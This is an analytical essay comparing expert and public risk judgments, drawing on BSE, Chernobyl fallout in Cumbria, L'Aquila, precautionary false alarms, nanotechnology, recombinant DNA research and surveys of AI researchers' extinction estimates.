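In April 1988 ministers appointed four scientists, led by the Oxford zoologist Richard Southwood, to advise on BSE, or mad cow disease. None of the four specialized in diseases of this kind. They reasoned mainly from scrapie, a similar disease that British sheep had carried for more than 200 years without any known harm to people. They thought that if BSE was scrapie in a new host, it would probably be harmless to people too.

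Their report, which ministers received in February 1989, said BSE was "most unlikely" to have any implications for human health. But the scientists added that the implications would be "extremely serious" if they were wrong, and that complete reassurance might take a decade or more because such diseases develop slowly. They also advised baby food makers to avoid certain offal. The Phillips Inquiry, a judge-led public inquiry that reported in 2000, asked why offal unsuitable for babies should be acceptable for everyone else.

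A week after receiving the report, and before publishing it, the agriculture ministry told Parliament that there was "no evidence that the disease can be transmitted to humans", according to Hansard (1989), the official record of debates. This was true but hardly reassuring. If the human disease takes 12 years to appear on average, with a standard deviation of 3 years, only about 1 in 740 infected people would fall ill within three years. Even if 200 people had caught it in 1986, there would have been a 76 percent chance that none of them had shown symptoms by 1989.

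### From "remote" to "safe"

The agriculture minister, John MacGregor, repeated the words "remote" and "most unlikely" when he presented the report to Parliament, according to Hansard. In April 1989 an opposition MP, Ron Davies, asked about the danger from cattle that were incubating BSE but did not yet look ill. Hansard shows that the junior minister replied with only the "most unlikely" sentence. These cattle were the hardest case because the law removed only visibly sick animals from the food supply.

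Two months later, MacGregor announced a ban on eating the brain, spinal cord and other cattle offal most likely to carry the infection. According to Hansard, he presented further action as "a matter of extreme prudence". The ban took effect in November 1989. The Phillips Inquiry considered it a vital protection but criticized the government for presenting it as an unnecessary extra, since slaughterhouse workers who believed that had little reason to be careful. In 1995 inspectors were still finding pieces of spinal cord attached to carcasses.

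In May 1990 vets reported that a pet cat had died of a disease similar to BSE, which suggested that BSE could infect other species. The government's chief medical officer responded that everyone could eat beef safely. John Gummer, who had succeeded MacGregor, tried to feed his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of the cameras. In December 1995 the health secretary, Stephen Dorrell, said on television that there was "no conceivable risk" of people catching BSE from cows. Neither official's claim appears in the Southwood report, and scientists had learned nothing since 1989 that ruled out transmission to people.

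On March 20, 1996, Dorrell told Parliament that scientists had found a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (CJD), a rare human brain disease, in ten people under 42. CJD usually affects much older people. The government's advisory committee thought the most likely explanation was exposure to BSE before the offal ban.

The Phillips Inquiry concluded that the government had not lied. Ministers and officials believed the risk was remote and were trying to prevent an overreaction, but the inquiry called their campaign of reassurance a mistake. It also found that people had cited Southwood's report for years as a scientific judgment that no further precautions were needed, and had lost sight of his warning. In *'Too secret...too late'*, Southwood accused the agriculture ministry of secrecy, of being too lenient with industry and of an "over-optimistic interpretation of scientific advice". His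 criticism is persuasive about the later statements, but he had an interest in blaming the ministry, and his own group's central judgment was also wrong.

The false reassurances may have caused fewer deaths than the story suggests. According to the UK Parliament, people's main exposure came before the 1989 offal ban, so most of the victims had probably caught the disease before Gummer bought the burger. Southwood doubted that anyone could ever attribute any death to lax enforcement after 1989. The greater harm was probably that people trusted later official reassurances less.

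### The deaths that did not happen

By February 10, 2025, the new disease, variant CJD, had killed 178 people in the United Kingdom, according to the National CJD Research & Surveillance Unit (2025). Doctors confirmed 123 of these cases by examining brain tissue and considered the other 55 probable. No known British patient was still alive, and nobody had died of it there since at least 2018. Other countries have reported about 50 cases.

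Some scientists had feared far worse. In 1990 the microbiologist Richard Lacey warned that Britain could virtually lose a generation. He was right that people could catch BSE, which the government's advisers had thought unlikely, but he overestimated the number of victims by a factor of many thousands. In 1997 Simon Cousens and colleagues estimated that as few as 75 or as many as 80,000 people would get the disease. In 2000 Azra Ghani, Neil Ferguson and colleagues found that the deaths by then were consistent with a final total of anywhere from 63 to 136,000.

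The ranges were so wide mainly because nobody knew the incubation period, the time from infection to illness. The 56 people who had died by the end of 1999 could have been a large share of a small epidemic or the first few victims of a huge one. The table shows two simplified cases in which all infections happened in 1989 and incubation periods follow a bell curve.

| | Short incubation | Long incubation |
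|---|---|---|
| Average incubation period | 12 years | 30 years |
| Standard deviation | 3 years | 6.5 years |
| Share of victims dead after 10 years | 25% | 0.1% |
| Final total, if 56 have died after 10 years | about 220 | about 54,000 |
| Deaths after 15 years | about 190 | about 560 |

The trend in deaths up to 1999 would have been little help in telling a short incubation period from a long one. The running total would have risen by about 60 percent in the tenth year with the short period and by about 70 percent with the long one, a difference that chance could easily hide. Five more years of data separate the two cases clearly. In fact, 148 people had died by the end of 2004.

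An average incubation period of 30 years was plausible. Kuru, a related disease that people in Papua New Guinea caught by eating dead relatives at funerals, has appeared more than 40 years after infection.

The researchers also had to guess how many people were susceptible. One gene comes in two versions, M and V, and each person inherits two copies. The Scientist reports that 42 percent of the British population has two M copies, 47 percent has one of each and 11 percent has two V copies. Everyone known to have variant CJD in the early years had two M copies, and scientists considered the other 58 percent resistant. The projections from 2000 covered only the 42 percent with two M copies. If the others were just slower to fall ill, the final total could be about 2.4 times as high. In 2016 a man with one copy of each version died of the disease, so that group is not completely immune.

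The dose needed to infect someone was just as uncertain. Roy Anderson and colleagues estimated in 1996 that Britons had eaten about 729,000 infected cattle. Britain actually had one death for about every 4,100 of these animals, whereas 136,000 deaths would have meant one for about every five.

Both ranges include 178, so it would be unfair to call them failed forecasts. Many news reports made the mistake of treating the upper end as a prediction. The estimates improved quickly with more data. In 2003 Ghani and colleagues expected about 40 more deaths among people with two M copies, with a range from 9 to 540, and 57 people have died since the period their data covered. Infection may still have been much more common than illness. A British study published in 2013 found abnormal proteins in about 1 in 2,000 stored appendixes, though a later study also found some in tissue from people who should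 have had no exposure to BSE.

### Sheep farmers in Cumbria after Chernobyl

After Chernobyl, another group of scientists relied on evidence from the wrong kind of soil, much as the BSE advisers had relied on the wrong animal disease. In early May 1986, heavy rain deposited radioactive cesium on the hills of Cumbria, in northwest England. Officials first said the effects would soon pass. On June 20 the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the affected areas. It expected the ban to last three weeks, but the last restrictions in Britain did not end until 2012.

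The three-week forecast was based on how cesium behaves in lowland soils, where clay minerals trap it and little gets back into the grass. Once rain had washed the cesium off the plants, the sheep should have been eating clean grass and excreting what they had already absorbed. But the Cumbrian hills have acid, peaty soil with little clay, so the cesium stayed available to plant roots and the sheep went on eating it.

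The sociologist Brian Wynne interviewed farmers in the area and described the dispute in *May the Sheep Safely Graze?* (1996). Officials advised farmers to keep their lambs longer in the valleys, where the grass was less contaminated. The farmers knew this would use up grass they needed later in the year. Scientists also tested whether spreading a clay mineral on the ground would reduce contamination, by comparing sheep fenced into small plots. Farmers objected that hill sheep do badly when penned in, which would distort the results. According to Wynne, the scientists later abandoned the trial for much the same reason, without crediting the farmers.

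Many of the farmers also suspected the nearby Sellafield nuclear site, which had released radioactivity in a fire in 1957. Officials replied that the mix of cesium isotopes matched fallout from Chernobyl. Fresh fallout contains a lot of cesium-134, which loses half its radioactivity in two years, while old fallout contains almost none. Later measurements indicated that only about half of the cesium came from Chernobyl and the rest from older sources such as weapons tests and Sellafield. The farmers were right that Chernobyl was not the whole explanation, although the measurements don't show how much came from Sellafield.

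Wynne's account shows that the official scientists lacked practical knowledge they could have gained by asking. It is weaker evidence that laypeople judge radiation better than specialists. The farmers understood grazing and the habits of sheep, but the three-week forecast failed because of soil chemistry. Some scientists had studied in the 1960s how cesium behaves in such soils, so the forecasters could have corrected their mistake by consulting other specialists. Harry Collins and Robert Evans argued in 2002 that the farmers were not really laypeople, because they had long, relevant experience despite having no certificates. On this view, the farmers and the radiation scientists were experts on different parts of the problem.

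### L'Aquila in 2009

In the Italian city of L'Aquila, the scientists' judgment was more cautious than the message the public heard. Small tremors had shaken the area for months, and a local technician was alarming people with earthquake predictions based on radon gas. On March 31, 2009, the day after a magnitude 4.1 tremor, a national commission of experts on major risks met in the city. In a phone call recorded by police, Guido Bertolaso, the head of Italy's civil protection agency, had called the meeting a media operation to calm the public.

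Before the meeting, Bertolaso's deputy, Bernardo De Bernardinis, told a television reporter that scientists saw no danger because the tremors were releasing energy. He agreed with the reporter's suggestion that people should relax with a glass of wine. At the meeting, the seismologist Enzo Boschi said a large earthquake was unlikely in the short term but he could not rule one out. Six days later, a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed 309 people. Relatives of some of the victims testified that the reassurance had persuaded their families to stay indoors that night, although people in the area traditionally went outside after a tremor.

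The claim about released energy was wrong. Each increase of one in magnitude means about 32 times as much energy, so an earthquake of magnitude 6.3 releases about 2,000 times as much as one of 4.1. A few hundred small tremors could not have made the large one harmless. If anything, a series of tremors is a reason for more concern. Suppose the chance of a damaging earthquake is normally 1 in 200,000 a day and the tremors raise it to 1 in 1,000. A seismologist can truthfully call such an earthquake unlikely, but the danger is 200 times higher than usual, and someone in a fragile stone house might reasonably choose to sleep elsewhere.

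In 2012 a court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists and engineers of manslaughter. In 2014 an appeals court acquitted the other six and upheld De Bernardinis's conviction but shortened his sentence. Italy's highest court confirmed both decisions. This seems fairer than convicting all seven, because he had made the public claim that the evidence did not support. But the scientists also bear some blame, because they knew people were waiting to hear from them and did not publicly correct him.

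### How common are false alarms?

BSE, Cumbria and L'Aquila are famous because the reassurances failed. Few people remember officials who correctly said that something was safe. Lists of expert failures therefore don't show how often experts fail, and lists of false alarms have the same problem.

Critics of precautionary regulation often claim that it makes governments act against risks that turn out not to exist. Hansen and Tickner tried to examine these false alarms systematically in a 2013 report for the European Environment Agency, *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. They searched the literature, interviewed specialists and collected 88 cases. Most came from a few books and articles by people who thought regulators had overreacted.

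*Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007) counted a case as a real false alarm only if regulators had taken measures against a suspected risk and later evidence showed, with at least "high confidence" (defined as 67 to 95 percent), that the activity did not pose that risk. It relied on international scientific reviews where they existed, then on national reviews and individual studies.

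Only four of the 88 cases passed. About a third concerned real risks, and in another third the evidence was still uncertain. In the rest, regulators had not acted, critics had considered only one of several dangers, or the argument was really about a new risk that the precaution itself might create.

The most expensive of the four was the American swine flu program of 1976. A new flu strain infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and one of them died. The strain resembled the one that had killed at least 40 million people in 1918 and 1919. President Ford's scientific advisers voted unanimously to vaccinate the whole country. Researchers in England then gave the virus to six volunteers, and only four developed even minor symptoms, but the program went ahead. The epidemic never came, and officials stopped the program because of a rare nerve disease, Guillain-Barré syndrome, after about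 40 million people had received the vaccine. The disease affected about 1 in 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with fewer than 1 in a million others.

Hansen and Tickner argue that the decision was still defensible, since the possible death toll was enormous and the best theories of the time pointed to an epidemic. They are probably right about preparing the vaccine, but giving it to people before the virus had spread is harder to defend. One adviser had suggested storing the vaccine until there were clearer signs of an epidemic, but the committee never properly discussed his idea.

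In 1977 the US Congress required warning labels on the sweetener saccharin because it caused bladder cancer in rats. Scientists later concluded that the process by which it causes cancer in rats doesn't occur in humans. Many toxicologists suspect that animal tests produce false alarms of this kind. The other two cases were American regulators' long reluctance to approve food irradiation and a 1971 decision to plant extra corn in case a crop disease returned on a large scale.

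Hansen and Tickner's data are too weak to support their conclusion that false alarms are rare compared with warnings that governments ignored, and that fear of false alarms is misplaced. They began with 88 cases that critics had complained about, not with all precautionary regulations, so the four false alarms they found don't show how often such regulations are mistaken. Those four also can't be compared with the list of ignored warnings in the same report, because its editors had been looking for ignored warnings. The European Environment Agency notes that only 5 of the report's 34 case studies describe precautionary action.

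The criteria also make it hard for a case to count as a false alarm. They exclude risks that were real but too small to justify the measures against them, although such cases are one of the main complaints about precaution. Acid rain counts as a real risk because it damaged some sensitive mountain forests, but this doesn't settle whether the regulations were worth their cost. The criteria also exclude uncertain cases. If regulators had acted in all of them and the activities later proved harmless, there would be more than thirty false alarms instead of four.

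Still, the researchers had good reason to demand strong evidence of safety. Under a weaker test, the ministry's statement in February 1989 that there was "no evidence" of BSE in humans would have counted as proof that worrying about beef was a false alarm. While preparing an earlier report, the European Environment Agency's editors had also asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution and received none they considered suitable, which suggests that clear cases were not easy to find, even for people who wanted to find them.

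### Reassurances that held

In 1998 Andrew Wakefield and colleagues published a study of 12 children that suggested a link between the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine and autism. Health agencies kept recommending the vaccine. Ten of Wakefield's co-authors withdrew their support for the suggested link in 2004, and the journal retracted the paper in 2010. Large studies have found no link, including a Danish study of more than 650,000 children published in 2019.

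Hansen and Tickner do not count the MMR scare as a false alarm because no government restricted the vaccine. (They also attribute the suspicion to thimerosal, a preservative that MMR vaccines have never contained.) But an alarm can do harm even if it leads to no regulation. Vaccination rates fell in Britain, and in 2012 and 2013 a measles outbreak around Swansea in Wales infected more than a thousand people, many of them children whose parents had refused the vaccine during the scare.

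People could have seen at the time that the reassurance about MMR had better support than the one about BSE. Researchers could compare large numbers of vaccinated and unvaccinated children, and signs of autism usually appear within a few years of birth. The BSE reassurance relied on an analogy with sheep and on a lack of human cases at a time when few would have appeared anyway. A reassurance deserves more trust if researchers have looked for the harm in a way that would probably have found it.

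Nobody knows how often official reassurances fail, because finding out would require listing every reassurance an agency gave over some period, including the forgotten ones, and checking each one years later. Ten famous failures would be alarming out of twenty reassurances but a good record out of 5,000.

Officials could make such a record more useful by stating probabilities. Southwood's group never put a number on "most unlikely". If they meant a 5 percent chance that BSE would harm people, the deaths alone do not prove that their estimate was badly calibrated. If twenty independent reassurances each have a 5 percent chance of being wrong, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will fail. However, a single case is enough to refute a claim of "no conceivable risk".

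## Nanotechnology, climate change and other hazards that worried scientists more

Experts saw less risk than the public in most of the surveys described so far, but scientists have been more worried than the public about several hazards, including some that their own research created. These exceptions are hard to explain if scientists see less risk simply because they like technology or trust the authorities, since they should then be less worried than the public about almost everything.

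### Nanotechnology in the United States

Nanotechnology uses particles and structures so small that they can behave differently from larger pieces of the same material. *Scientists worry about some risks more than the public* (Scheufele, Corley and colleagues, 2007) compared 363 American nanotechnology scientists and engineers with 1,015 American adults. The scientists were experts on the technology itself, chosen from about 1,000 authors whose work in the field other researchers had cited at least five times. They answered by mail and the public by telephone, but the questions had identical wording.

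The scientists were more optimistic about the benefits, such as better treatments for disease. The public was more worried than the scientists about five of the seven possible harms in the survey: loss of privacy, loss of jobs, use by terrorists, an arms race and self-replicating robots. According to NSF, the US science funding agency, about 1 in 10 members of the public saw a risk from the robots, compared with 1 in 20 scientists.

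The scientists were more worried than the public about pollution and new health problems. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Nanotech's health, environment impacts worry scientists* reports that 20 percent of scientists and 15 percent of the public were concerned about pollution, and more than 30 percent of scientists and 20 percent of the public about health. With samples of this size, the standard error of each difference is between 2 and 3 percentage points, so chance could more easily explain the 5-point gap on pollution than the gap of more than 10 points on health.

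These scientists had built their careers on nanotechnology, so an affiliation effect should have made them less worried about its dangers. Warnings about unstudied health effects can also attract research money, but most of it would go to toxicologists. Scheufele and colleagues think the scientists had heard more about the possible health risks. Scientific bodies such as Britain's Royal Society had called for more safety research, while the press mostly covered the benefits. If so, the public worried less because they had heard less about the risks, not because they had dismissed them, and many people may never have thought about them.

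### A Swiss survey with the opposite result

In the same year, Siegrist, Keller and colleagues (2007), in *Laypeople's and Experts' Perception of Nanotechnology Hazards*, reported that experts saw less risk in nanotechnology than laypeople did. They surveyed 375 laypeople and 46 experts in Switzerland about 20 uses of nanotechnology, as well as asbestos, mobile phones and genetically modified tomatoes. Nanowerk's *Trust will be a key factor in the public's acceptance of nanotechnology* (2007) explains that participants read a short description of each and rated it on a five-point scale. (A later paper, Scholz and Siegrist (2008), in *Low Risks, High Public Concern*, gives the result correctly in the main text but reverses it in the conclusions.)

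Differences between the questions may explain part of the contradiction. The Americans said whether nanotechnology might lead to a particular kind of harm, while the Swiss rated the risk of particular products, from sunscreen to ammunition. Suppose an expert rates 2 of the 20 products as very dangerous (5) and the rest as harmless (1). This expert would agree that nanotechnology may cause health problems, but would give an average rating of only 1.4. A layperson who vaguely suspects all 20 and rates each a 2 would have a higher average without expecting serious harm from any of them.

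The country may also matter. Europeans had recently had a long dispute over genetically modified food, and the Swiss laypeople rated genetically modified tomatoes as riskier than any use of nanotechnology. Scheufele and colleagues cite earlier research describing Americans as unusually optimistic about technology.

The choice of experts could matter as much as either of these. The 46 Swiss experts were a convenience sample, chosen because they were easy to recruit. In *Scientists versus Regulators*, Beaudrie, Satterfield and colleagues (2014) analyzed 404 responses from American and Canadian experts. Among those who develop nanomaterials, 61 percent thought the benefits would greatly outweigh the risks, compared with 44 percent of scientists who study effects on health and the environment, and 28 percent of regulators and scientists in government agencies. The government group was also the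 most likely to say it did not know.

Sex explains little of the gap between the developers and the government group. Men made up 89 percent of the developers but only 65 percent of the government group, whose average score was 0.66 points lower on a five-point scale. Even if women scored half a point lower than men in the same job, the difference in sex ratio would account for only about 0.12 points of the gap. Experts who thought the risks of nanomaterials were new, or who saw more risk in technologies generally, also saw more risk in nanotechnology.

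Scheufele and colleagues chose their experts from scientists who had published on nanotechnology. Beaudrie and colleagues later chose their developers in much the same way, and those developers were the least worried of that study's three groups. A survey of toxicologists and regulators might therefore have found an even larger gap with the American public on health. But the American and Swiss surveys differed in questions, country and experts, so nobody can say how much each of these contributed to their different results.

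### The Environmental Protection Agency's ranking

In 1986 the head of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked about 75 of its managers and experts to compare the problems the agency might work on. They divided environmental problems into 31 areas and ranked these separately for cancer, other illness, damage to nature, and other losses such as damage to buildings (Morgenstern 1987, *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency*). They did not combine the four rankings. The agency published the results in February 1987 as *Unfinished Business*.

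The rankings differed sharply from the results of Roper Organization opinion polls. According to EPA Journal's *Environmental Risk* (1987), the public was very concerned about hazardous waste and accidents at chemical plants, which the staff ranked medium or low. The staff gave relatively high rankings to pesticides, indoor air pollution, chemicals in consumer products, workers' exposure to chemicals, and global warming, but public concern about these was medium or low.

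Some of the disagreement came from how the staff defined risk. They deliberately ignored whether people choose a risk, are used to it or share it fairly. They also considered total harm across the country, which makes a local danger look small. Suppose a waste site gives each of 1,000 neighbors a 1 in 1,000 chance of cancer, while an indoor pollutant gives each of 240 million Americans a 1 in 100,000 chance. The site would cause one case of cancer and the pollutant 2,400, but each neighbor would face 100 times as much risk from the waste as from the pollutant.

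The public seems to have understood that waste is a local problem. In the Roper polls, 76 percent called chemical waste disposal a most serious environmental problem, but only 16 percent thought toxic waste was close enough to their homes to threaten their own health. They were worried about other people or about a principle, perhaps that a company has no right to poison a town's water even if the town is small.

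The staff also ranked only the risk that remained under existing controls. Hazardous waste may have ranked low partly because the government was already spending heavily on it. A person could agree with the ranking and still want that spending to continue.

The staff's rankings were also very uncertain. Morgenstern, who directed the agency's policy analysis office, wrote that toxicologists understood only several hundred of the thousands of potentially toxic chemicals in use. The staff had to fill such gaps with judgment. According to EPA Journal, every expert was surprised by at least some of the results, so their opinions before the exercise may have been closer to the public's than the published rankings were.

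In the Oregon study, experts judged risk by annual deaths and laypeople by possible disasters, but these roles were reversed for global warming. The EPA's staff ranked it high because it could affect the entire world, even though it would have scored low on deaths in 1987. The public was not very concerned about it.

The EPA's priorities followed public opinion more closely than the staff's rankings. GAO, the auditing agency of the US Congress, reported the same mismatch and attributed part of it to environmental laws, which left the EPA little freedom to move money toward the larger risks.

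### Climate change and genetically modified food

Public concern about global warming grew slowly after *Unfinished Business*. Gallup (2000) found that 35 percent of Americans worried about it a great deal in 1989 and 40 percent in 2000. Toxic waste still worried many more people, 64 percent in April 2000 according to Gallup (2004).

*Public and Scientists' Views on Science and Society* (2015), a Pew Research Center report, compared the American public with members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, whose Colorado and New Mexico members had answered the nuclear waste survey. Among the scientists, 87 percent thought climate change was mostly due to human activity, compared with 50 percent of the public. The gap in concern was wider, with 77 percent of the scientists and 33 percent of the public calling it a very serious problem. Most of these scientists did not study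 the climate, so many were relying on other scientists' work.

Two surveys from 2021 suggest that a large gap remained between scientists and the public. In *Consensus Revisited*, Myers and colleagues found that 91 percent of 2,780 earth scientists attributed global warming mostly to human activity, and agreement was higher among those who had published most about climate. About 60 percent of Americans gave the same answer in a survey by Yale and George Mason universities. The two surveys worded their questions differently, so the size of the gap is approximate. Neither figure measures worry, because someone can accept the cause of warming and still expect it to do little harm. The American public is also deeply divided by party, so many laypeople are about as concerned as the scientists.

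Scientists were less worried than the public about genetically modified food. In Pew's 2015 comparison, 88 percent of the scientists but only 37 percent of the public considered it generally safe to eat. Since these were the same scientists, neither general confidence in technology nor a general tendency to worry can explain both results. A simpler explanation is that they accepted the main research conclusions on each subject.

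Evidence other than the scientists' agreement supports those conclusions. Thermometers show that the world has warmed, roughly as climate models predicted. On genetically modified food, a 2016 review by the US National Academies compared disease trends in North America, where people had eaten a lot of it since the 1990s, with trends in western Europe, where they had eaten little. It found no differences that the food could explain. Such a comparison could miss a small effect but would probably reveal a large one. It does not address objections to genetically modified crops that come from distrust of the companies selling them.

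### The pause in recombinant DNA research

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, making what is called recombinant DNA, and to copy it inside bacteria. The usual host was *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut, and some biologists feared an altered strain could escape from a laboratory and spread a toxin gene or DNA from a tumor virus.

In July 1974 eleven leading researchers, headed by Paul Berg of Stanford University, published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off the experiments that worried them most. Researchers generally complied. In February 1975 about 150 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference center in California and agreed that most of the work could resume with safeguards. Experiments that seemed more dangerous required more secure laboratories, and some also required weakened bacteria that could hardly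 survive outside the laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health turned these ideas into detailed rules in 1976.

The public became more alarmed just as many scientists were becoming less alarmed. Slovic and colleagues wrote in 1980 that leaders of the field quickly regretted mentioning such remote risks. They cite a 1978 account in which the public first praised the scientists for their responsibility, then focused on the most frightening scenarios, and finally attacked them. They attribute this to availability, because discussing an unlikely danger makes it easier to imagine.

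But the public also had a good reason to worry. Scientists rarely stop their own research, so when they do, an outsider can reasonably infer that the danger is serious. The alarm could also be calmed. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some of the work at Harvard and MIT. A panel of residents questioned scientists for months, then recommended letting the work continue with a few extra precautions, and the council agreed in 1977.

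The National Institutes of Health began to relax the rules substantially in 1978. By then researchers had found that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* survived poorly in the human gut and was very unlikely to become a dangerous germ. Malcolm Martin, Wallace Rowe and colleagues also tested one of the original fears. They gave mice bacteria carrying DNA from a mouse tumor virus, and reported in 1979 that this rarely or never infected the mice with the virus. Evidence of this kind was more trustworthy than assurances from the scientists who wanted looser rules, because they also wanted to do the experiments that the rules restricted.

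The alarm was probably false for most of the restricted experiments. Laboratories later did far more of this work under looser rules without starting an epidemic, so the lack of accidents under the strict rules doesn't show that those rules prevented any. That record is weaker evidence about the most dangerous experiments, such as those with deadly germs, which still require secure laboratories.

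The pause may still have been a good decision. Suppose that in 1974 unrestricted research seemed to have a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting an epidemic that would kill a million people, and that seven months of planning could remove the danger. Planning would save 100 lives on average. If the delay held back medicines that would save 100 people a year, about 58 people would die because of it. The pause would then be worthwhile, even though there was a 99.99 percent chance that no epidemic would have started without it. If the chance of an epidemic were 1 in 100,000, planning would save only 10 lives on average, and the pause would not be worthwhile. Nobody knew the real probability, which is a reason to prefer a short pause that produces evidence to a permanent ban.

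Like the biologists, the scientists behind the 1976 swine flu program acted against a disaster that never came. The biologists' precaution was easy to reverse, unlike the vaccination of 40 million people. Scientists who warn about their own technology, as some AI specialists have since done, may be wrong about the danger and still be right to ask for time to study it.

### Slow and invisible harm

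One way to make sense of these cases is that scientists worry more about harm that is slow, invisible and statistical, while the public worries more about harm that is dreaded and imposed by someone else. Statistical harm shows up in death rates, but nobody can trace it to particular victims. The American nanotechnology survey fits this pattern well, since scientists were more worried about illness and pollution, and the public about surveillance, terrorism and lost jobs. (Scientists may also have had less to say about jobs because they are not economists.)

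A wider set of hazards fits this pattern less well. In *Reducing Risk* (1990), the EPA's Science Advisory Board reviewed the 1987 rankings and compared the risks again. *Comparing perceptions of risk* presents the board's priorities alongside an American poll from March 1990.

| Hazard | Among the advisers' priorities | Americans who called it very serious |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous waste sites | No | 66% |
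| Oil spills | No | 60% |
| Damage to the ozone layer | Yes | 60% |
| Pesticides | Yes | 52% |
| Climate change | Yes | 48% |
| Indoor air pollution | Yes | 22% |
| Radon | Yes | 17% |

Radon gas is the best example of a hazard that worried scientists more than the public. It has no color or smell, and any cancer it causes appears years later. The Eagleton Poll (1987) found that the vast majority of people in New Jersey greatly underestimated both how widespread radon was in the state and the chance that their own homes had a problem.

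But hazardous waste can also cause cancer years later, through invisible chemicals in the groundwater, and it came first in the table. A hazard can therefore be slow and invisible without seeming minor to the public. Many people fear nuclear waste, pesticides and genetically modified food because they cannot see the harm. The main difference between hazardous waste and radon seems to be that a company dumped the waste, while radon comes from the ground. EPA Journal similarly notes that the public worries less about hazards without a "scapegoat".

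The loss of the ozone layer is another exception. It is gradual and invisible, yet equal numbers of Americans called it and oil spills very serious. The makers and users of a few chemicals were clearly to blame, and the result, skin cancer, was frightening. Climate change is much harder to blame on anyone in particular because almost everyone contributes to it.

Scientists do not always agree with one another about hazards that cause harm slowly, such as pesticides. The EPA's staff ranked pesticides as a higher risk than the public did, but in Pew's 2015 comparison 68 percent of scientists and only 28 percent of the public thought food grown with pesticides was safe to eat. Toxicologists also tended to see less risk in chemicals than the public did. The EPA and Pew results are compatible if the risk to each person is tiny but nearly everyone is exposed. Public concern may also have changed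 between the surveys.

Recombinant DNA does not fit this pattern either. The scientists who raised the alarm feared an epidemic, which would have been sudden, dreaded and imposed on everyone outside the laboratory. They worried before the public did because they already knew about the experiments. The same may be true of nanotechnology and of global warming in 1987. If so, some of these gaps reflect how quickly news spreads, not what kinds of harm each group fears.

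All these cases are also a biased test, because people remember them as surprising disagreements. The thirty hazards in the Oregon study are a less biased test, since the researchers did not choose them for that reason. Of the four that the experts rated as riskier than laypeople did, X-rays fit the pattern, and so does non-nuclear electric power to the extent that its deaths come from air pollution. Surgery and swimming do not, because a death on the operating table or in a lake is usually quick and easy to see. All four, however, killed more people than most laypeople realized.

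## What AI researchers, safety researchers, forecasters and the public estimate

Some AI developers have warned that AI could cause a disaster, as did the biologists who paused their own experiments in 1974. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused both AI companies of gambling with humanity's future. Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic on making AI systems follow human values, then put the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years at more than 10 percent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026).

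Some insiders give higher estimates. Palisade Research, a nonprofit, published interviews with twelve current and former employees of leading AI companies. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about one half, and that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10 percent or more. But Palisade found these people through its own contacts and acknowledges that members of safety teams are overrepresented, so the interviews do not measure how common such alarm is among insiders.

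### Four surveys of AI researchers

The best-known surveys come from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. It surveyed 352 researchers in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in December 2024. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, which reports the latest survey, came out only in September 2026. All the respondents had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. They are experts on how AI works, but few specialize in how it might cause a catastrophe.

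In 2016 the researchers considered a future in which machines do every task better and more cheaply than people. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that their median estimate of the chance that the long-run effect would be "extremely bad", such as human extinction, was 5 percent. In 2023 AI Impacts also asked for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median of 1,321 answers was 5 percent and the mean 16.2 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). By December 2024 the median had risen to 10 percent and the mean to 18.3 percent, as the Hungarian news site Portfolio reports in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

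The means are much higher than the medians because a minority of researchers give very high estimates. If five people answer 0, 1, 5, 10 and 65 percent, the median is 5 percent and the mean is 16.2 percent. A newspaper could truthfully report either as the typical estimate, but neither would show how much the five people disagree.

The doubling of the median also overstates how much opinion changed. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5 to 10 percent when only a few of them change their minds. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that in 2023 between 37.8 and 51.4 percent of researchers, depending on the question, gave at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. Portfolio reports that in December 2024, 51 percent did so across all versions of the extinction question, and 26 percent gave at least a 25 percent chance.

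### Safety researchers, superforecasters and the public

AI safety researchers, whose main work is preventing harm from advanced AI, give higher estimates than AI researchers in general. *Existential risk from AI survey results* describes a 2021 survey answered by 44 people working on long-term risks from AI. In February 2026, before a conference on threats to humanity's survival, 59 leaders and researchers from AI safety and related fields gave a median of 25 percent for extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. Their question wasn't limited to AI, and the figure covers only attendees who let the organizers publish their answers.

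The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to improve predictions, held a tournament in 2022 to compare experts with superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events over months or a few years. According to Rose Hadshar and FRI, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts, discussed them and revised them from June to October. About thirty of the experts specialized in AI. In the tournament, extinction meant fewer than 5,000 people surviving.

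There are several recent polls of the American public. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes one by Yahoo News and the polling company YouGov, and The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* describes one by Reuters and Ipsos.

| Group and date | People | What they judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2016 | 352 in the survey | Chance of an "extremely bad" long-run effect, such as extinction, from machines that outdo people at every task | Median 5% |
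| AI researchers, 2023 | 1,321 | Chance that AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | 1,580 in the survey | Same as 2023 | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| AI safety researchers, 2021 | 44 | Chance that the future is drastically less valuable because AI systems don't do what the people deploying them intended | Median 30% |
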